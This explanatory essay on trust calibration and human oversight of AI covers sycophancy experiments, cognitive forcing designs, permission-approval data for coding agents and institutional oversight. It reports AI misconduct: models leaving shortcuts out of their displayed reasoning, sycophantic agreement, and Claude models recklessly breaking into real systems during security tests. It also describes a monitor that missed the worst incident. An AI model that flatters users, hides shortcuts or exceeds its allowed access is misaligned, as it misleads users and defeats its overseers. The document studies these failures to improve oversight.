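Even when the reasoning is left alone, it is incomplete, since 11.2% of shortcuts already went unmentioned. Displayed reasoning is therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a model writes that it is taking a shortcut, a user has good reason to distrust the result, but reasoning that mentions no shortcut is weak evidence that the model took none.

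### Purpose and the agreeable assistant

Users need to know what an assistant's training rewarded, as well as the developer's stated aim that it be helpful and accurate. Developers commonly train assistants on people's ratings of their replies, and people do not always prefer the most accurate reply. This can produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when criticism would help them more.

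*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares four versions of an assistant made from one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, told one version to put accuracy before agreement, one to be gently supportive, and one to agree even at the expense of accuracy. The fourth, the baseline, had no such instruction. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pressing for another answer, accuracy was 81.9% for the accuracy-first version, 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the version told to agree.

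Two hundred people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 used one to improve their emails. They rated the accuracy-first assistant as less respectful and satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. Their ratings of the baseline and the two agreeable versions did not differ significantly. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had very poor resolution, because accuracy under pressure differed by 51 points between two assistants that they trusted about equally.

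The participants had little chance to discover this difference, because policy discussions and email advice do not test factual accuracy. With roughly 50 people per version in each study, a small preference for flattery could also have gone undetected. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), however, reports that people trusted a sycophantic model's performance 6% to 8% more than a non-sycophantic one's and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. The damage in Naveed and Fain's experiments was limited, since neither the quality of the finished emails nor how often people changed their opinions differed significantly between versions.

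Sycophancy also corrupts the evidence users need to correct their trust. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a user testing a hypothesis $h^*$. An honest source would draw examples from $p(d\mid\text{true process})$, the distribution the world produces, but a sycophantic assistant draws them from $p(d\mid h^*)$, the distribution expected if $h^*$ were true. Even a perfectly rational user who takes these examples as honest evidence will become more certain without getting closer to the truth.

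### Voice and other superficial cues

Agreement is one of several features that can raise trust without giving users any information about capability. Lee and See cautioned designers about humanlike features such as conversational speech, because people may then expect the system to have human abilities. They also cited evidence that pilots followed an aid's advice blindly more often when it included detailed pictures.

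*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested two such cues on 1,530 American adults. People rated a simulated language model's answers as more accurate when they came in both speech and text than in text alone. Whether the model called itself "I" or "the system" had no consistent effect across the sample. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, gave lower ratings for trust and accuracy, but speech raised perceived accuracy in every generation. The study measured ratings, so it does not show how much more often people would act on a spoken answer.

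### Making people think first

Another approach is to change what users do before they accept an answer. Cognitive forcing functions are design features that interrupt quick acceptance, for example by asking for the user's own answer first or by imposing a delay. Much of the research on using them with AI advice starts from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). *To Trust or to Think* found that these designs reduced overreliance more than showing explanations alone. However, people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. The designs also gave more benefit to people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may not be the people who most need help.

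Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three interventions in an experiment with 400 online workers. One added a reminder to verify the information. Another highlighted words that the model had assigned a low probability. The third gave the reasoning but left participants to work out which answer it supported. All participants answered first, saw advice that was equally likely to be good or bad, and answered again.

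The table gives results for logical reasoning questions from a law-school admission test, counting only cases where the first answer and the advice differed. Unlike Schemmer and colleagues, Bo and colleagues count a switch to wrong advice as overreliance even if the first answer was also wrong. The last column is calculated from their rates, assuming those rates would stay the same with a better assistant.

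| Intervention | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Good decisions if half the advice is right | Good decisions if 90% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting and implicit answers helped people resist wrong advice, but also seemed to make them reject more correct advice, although the latter effects were not statistically significant. The trade-off looks worthwhile when the assistant is right 50% of the time, but at 90% accuracy it would leave people worse off than no intervention. Experimenters usually make their assistants wrong more often than is typical, so their results may overstate the benefits of any design that encourages general suspicion.

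The reminder did best, although it was the simplest of the three. It significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice on two law-test questions (p = 0.04), but not on a second task in which people estimated the number of beans or sweets in a jar. This was the only significant improvement in the 12 comparisons of this kind that Bo and colleagues ran, so it could easily be chance. They also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes.

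Implicit answers took the most time to use. In the jar task, people who had to finish the calculation themselves spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time spent on their first answer, as those who received it directly. By the most sensitive measure, they moved towards helpful advice only 67% of the time, compared with 91% for those who received it directly. Some apparently decided that working out the advice was not worth the effort.

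Even the participants with no intervention had to answer before seeing advice, which is itself a cognitive forcing function. Comparisons with this group therefore measure what a further intervention adds. People who consult an assistant without first answering themselves may rely on it more than any group in the experiment did.

### Adapting to the user's trust

Extra caution may help people who trust an assistant too much but harm those who trust it too little, so an assistant might do better by treating the two groups differently. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this by having participants work through 30 science questions or medical cases and rate their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10 after each question or case. When trust fell below 5, the assistant gave reasons for its next answer. When trust rose above 8, it gave reasons why its next answer might be wrong.

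Most of the experiments used a simulated assistant, but one used a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, with 30 people in each group answering science questions. These are the results for questions where the participant's trust was low or high and their first answer differed from the model's:

| Measure | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right answers when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
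| Accepted wrong answers when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers correct, low and high trust combined | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Showing explanations all the time worked less well. In the medical task, constant supporting explanations reduced doctors' accuracy. Timing therefore seems to matter, although the explanations may not account for all of the improvement. In the first experiment, only people who received a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause with no explanation reduced overreliance when trust was high. Showing people with low trust a message that the AI was thinking did not help.

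An ordinary assistant has no measure of how much its user trusts it, and asking after every answer would be tiresome. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the interaction so far. The best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported, and no method reliably identified moments of high or low trust. Participants also learned the right answer every time, which users often do not. Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that without such feedback, trust may not rise and fall with the AI's accuracy.

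A deeper problem is that the method responds to how much a user trusts the assistant, regardless of whether that trust is well calibrated. Trust of 9 out of 10 is appropriate for an assistant that is nearly always right, and regularly giving its users reasons for doubt could cause the underreliance that the design is meant to prevent. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the assistant's trustworthiness. That would require a designer to know both how much the user trusts the assistant and how reliable it is on the question at hand.

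## Human oversight as a safeguard

Human oversight means that a person monitors an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. An AI system's advice has no effect until a person acts on it, but when an agent does the work itself, by running code or sending messages, its actions take effect unless a person steps in. Overseers must notice failures in work the system is doing alone, often without a question to answer or a signal to look. Relying on the system then means leaving it unchecked. Some agents ask permission before they act, which turns part of the overseer's job back into yes-or-no decisions.

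Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

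Lee and See write that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical". They meant this as a benefit, since it lets people work with colleagues and machines they cannot watch. But it also points to a difficulty with any rule that requires human oversight. Lawmakers and developers most want a supervisor where a system does too much, too fast, for anyone to follow, and trust tends to replace supervision in those conditions.

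The case for oversight as a safeguard rests on four premises:

1. The overseer has the time and power to intervene.
2. The overseer can recognise an error.
3. The overseer's attention lasts when failures are rare.
4. The overseer's assumptions about the system and its setting are true.

Human oversight can fail as a safeguard if even one of its requirements is missing. For example, an alert expert with a stop button will not press it if they believe the system isn't connected to anything real.

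### Time and power to intervene

Programmers adopted AI agents early, so the best field data comes from coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, users then had to approve each action. New users switched to fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

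Anthropic infers that experienced users now oversee agents differently, letting them work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This may be more effective than approving every step, and it is the best reply to the objection that nobody has time to supervise an agent. The data on interruptions only partly support that reply. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the interruption rate does not measure how many harmful actions people caught or missed.

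An interruption also comes too late if the action is irreversible. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions by agents using its models through its API were irreversible, few enough for people to examine closely. Claude classified the actions for this estimate, and Anthropic could not always see what happened to them afterwards.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested what people do when they have both the time and the power to intervene. They gave 248 people an agent that planned and carried out six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct each step as the agent carried it out, do both or do neither. Neither editing the plan nor correcting the steps made participants' trust match the quality of the plans or results more closely.

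Between 75% and 97% of each group judged the good plans correctly, but only 3% to 27% did so for the flawed ones. The second range understates how well people judged, because He and colleagues counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake, and the agent successfully completed one of those plans 78% of the time without help. A currency task is a fairer test because its plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one unless somebody edited the plan. Among people who could edit it, only 10% to 13% got a correct result.

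Involving people sometimes helped. On a travel task, the agent tended to pick an itinerary that broke the instructions, and letting people correct its steps raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%. But editing made the three good plans slightly worse on average. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so its error rates are weak evidence about current agents. The experiment is still useful evidence that people who can edit an agent's work may not realize when they need to.

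### Recognising an error

Overseers need to be able to tell a failure from a success, which is difficult when the system knows more than they do. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right.

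Chandra and colleagues initially marked several of Astra's other answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case. An overseer who had trusted the original solutions and overridden Astra would have replaced right answers with wrong ones.

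*Humanity's Last Exam*, a test written by experts, has a similar problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of 98 physics questions from the test on which a model's answers had been marked wrong. The auditors attributed 86 of these failures to errors in the test, four to the grader and eight to the model. Both cases involve marking against an answer key, which is easier than overseeing live work. They also reveal errors only where the model and the key disagreed, since nobody would have had a reason to recheck a question on which both were wrong in the same way.

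The physics results also support human oversight, because disagreement prompted a second look that found the truth. An overseer's first verdict can be useful even if it is wrong, provided it starts an investigation, though investigating takes time and access to experts, and the action has to wait. Recognising danger can also take less knowledge than checking a result. Someone who cannot follow a calculation may still see that a command would delete a customer database. It therefore makes sense to ask which kinds of error a particular overseer can recognise.

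### Attention when failures are rare

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a reviewer catches 90% of the harmful actions they examine closely.

| What the reviewer examines | Harmful actions examined | Harmful actions stopped | Checks per harmful action stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | 2 | about 2 (1.8) | about 1,100 |
| Everything | 10 | 9 | about 1,100 |
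| The riskiest 20%, if it includes 8 of the 10 | 8 | about 7 (7.2) | about 280 |

Random checking misses about eight of the ten harmful actions, and each one it stops takes as much work as it would under full review. Full review is worthwhile if preventing one harmful action is worth more than about 1,100 checks, which may be true of deleted customer records but not of an overwritten scratch file. At 30 seconds a check, it would take 83 hours. Choosing which actions to check saves most of this effort, but only if the reviewer can tell in advance which ones are likely to be harmful.

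The reviewer probably catches less than the assumed 90%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the coding agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 13.6%, a reviewer who looked at all 10,000 actions would stop one or two of the ten harmful ones.

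Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people protecting their own files may do better. Low stakes explain the decline during sessions less convincingly, because the stakes stayed the same. However, testers who had answered more requests may have differed in other ways.

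Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and suspects that many do so by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer in the example above would approve 99.9% of actions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to single commands. But people can reject a plan because they want something different, and He and colleagues' study shows that they can also miss a plan's flaws.

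People who are careful in one part of overseeing AI may not be careful in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. An action can do damage that never appears in the code, such as exposing a password. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. The survey cannot establish why, and heavy users may simply hear about more incidents. But this finding gives little reason to expect that awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 calls for, will be enough to prevent it.

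Wu and colleagues also found that the autonomy developers gave their agents varied more by developer than by activity. In Lee's terms, this might indicate low functional specificity. However, autonomy measures reliance rather than trust, and the pattern might also reflect differences in the developers' projects.

The best way to address the limits of human oversight is to demand less of people's attention. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated approval requests burden users, and that referring a decision to a person achieves little if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it. Developers already do some of their oversight before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes oversight as a changing set of practices that begins with configuration and planning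 and continues through verification. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. Limits on what an agent can access work even when nobody is watching, provided they are actually in place.

### The overseer's assumptions

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to find secret information in a fictional network and was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew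 this.

The other three premises may have nearly held. The staff were experts, the tests left detailed records, and Anthropic stopped all its security tests on the day it found signs of the problem. But each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the earliest incident was in January, six months before Anthropic began the review that led to the discoveries. People who believed the models could reach only fictional systems had little reason to watch for attacks on real ones.

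This looks like misuse in Lee and See's sense, since nobody noticed that the assumption had failed. That is an interpretation, and neither Anthropic nor Lee and See make the comparison. Lee and See's examples are of operators using automation to get a job done, while the testers here relied on the test environment being isolated. Like the crew of the Royal Majesty, they could have had good reason to trust how the machinery usually performed and still have been wrong about its state at the time.

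Anthropic's first explanation also relied on the doubtful assumption that what the models wrote showed what they believed. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned, and that they had discounted strong evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly pursued the task. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Displayed reasoning is limited evidence of a model's beliefs for investigators as much as for users. Anthropic also found that the models had stuck to their assigned tasks and had not tried to hide what they did.

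Assumptions can be tested, often with less effort than it takes to check an agent's every action. In Anthropic's case, an individual watching a screen could have done very little of this testing. Anthropic says it would have helped to check every route to the internet beforehand and to monitor the tests as they ran. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. It also arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

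### Shifting the burden to institutions

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that the burden of preventing an algorithm's failures should not fall on the individual overseer. He reviewed 41 policies and found that people cannot reliably do the oversight the policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. When something goes wrong, the nominal overseer can be blamed for a failure they had little chance of preventing.

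Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the case before the agency could go ahead. Under such a rule, the agency would have to show how many planted errors its reviewers catch, and whether they still catch them at the end of a shift, rather than simply promise that a person will approve each action.

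Green's proposal for institutional oversight deals better with the problems of time and attention than telling individuals to be careful. It helps less with false assumptions, because institutions have those too. Anthropic and its test partner were both specialist organisations, and a misunderstanding between them contributed to the incidents. But institutions can discover their mistakes in ways individuals can't, such as through large-scale searches and outside investigators. The proposal concerns government algorithms, and a private company deploying an agent may face no comparable public review.

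### Trusting as a process

In their revision of the 2004 framework, published online in 2021 and in print in 2023, Erin Chiou and John D. Lee argue that designers should support a process of trusting rather than aim to maximise or even calibrate trust. They propose doing this through responsivity, a system's ability to adjust usefully to the person and the situation. Researchers who study calibration mostly ask how automation influences people. Chiou and Lee also ask how people can influence automation, and how the two resolve conflicting goals.

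In oversight, the system would then share the work of deciding when a person should step in. Claude Code does something like this when it stops to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. A system that asks when it is unsure also gives no warning when it is confidently wrong, so the overseer still needs an independent idea of what the system can do.

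Responsivity is also hard to measure. Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, describe a pilot project, funded by the US Department of Defense, to build a tool for the purpose. (Jessica Lee is not John D. Lee.) The project team listed 15 issues that could affect an operator's trust in a machine and grouped them under five criteria:

- *Ability:* the machine has the resources for its task and gives timely notice when it does not.
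- *Human-centred:* it anticipates the person's needs and notices when they miss a signal.
- *Collaboration:* it is clear who does what, and the machine takes the initiative when appropriate.
- *Contextualisation:* the machine monitors and interprets changes in its surroundings.
- *Prioritisation:* it puts shared goals ahead of the individual's own when the two conflict.

The tool was unfinished when the team wrote about it. They were still reviewing the 315 most relevant of 2,981 titles from a literature search. They reported substantial support for each criterion, but had not yet turned the criteria into a scoring guide or tested it with people. The prioritisation criterion could cause trouble for oversight, because an order to stop might count as a conflict between an individual's goal and a shared one. A system could then score well and still be hard for its immediate overseer to correct.

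### AI systems as checkers

If people are slow and their attention fades, AI systems could do part of the checking. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Some developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) already let agents review code several times before looking at it themselves, reasoning that "agents and humans catch different types of errors."

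In Anthropic's experiment, the testers rarely caught the dangerous commands that the automated check missed. They caught only six of those 116 commands, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the check had blocked. Adding their judgement to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. More attentive reviewers might catch more, but a good automated check also makes the remaining failures rarer, which makes the reviewer's job harder.

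An AI checker needs to identify when a check is worthwhile. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested this with 324 simulated scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner. The model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, pay for a check or take over. The rules give every probability and cost, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice each time. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of seven models, made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, and the weakest, Qwen3.8 27B, did so in 56.5%.

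Six of the seven models repeatedly made unnecessary checks. Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 of the 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to check, and Gemini 3.8 Flash checked in 26. One such check cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. More than half of the unnecessary checks could not have improved the later decisions. Some models also skipped useful checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in eight of 42 cases. Chu and Huang conclude that how often a model checks is a poor measure of how well it calibrates its reliance.

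Sol's score shows that a model can make these decisions almost perfectly when it knows the rules. In real work, nobody tells the model how likely an agent is to fail or how bad a failure would be, and the most serious failure may be one that nobody anticipated. What the model is told about its setting is also always true in the simulation, but it was false in Anthropic's security tests. When Anthropic later tried a new AI monitor on the records of those incidents, the monitor missed the most worrying one because it too accepted that the environment was simulated.
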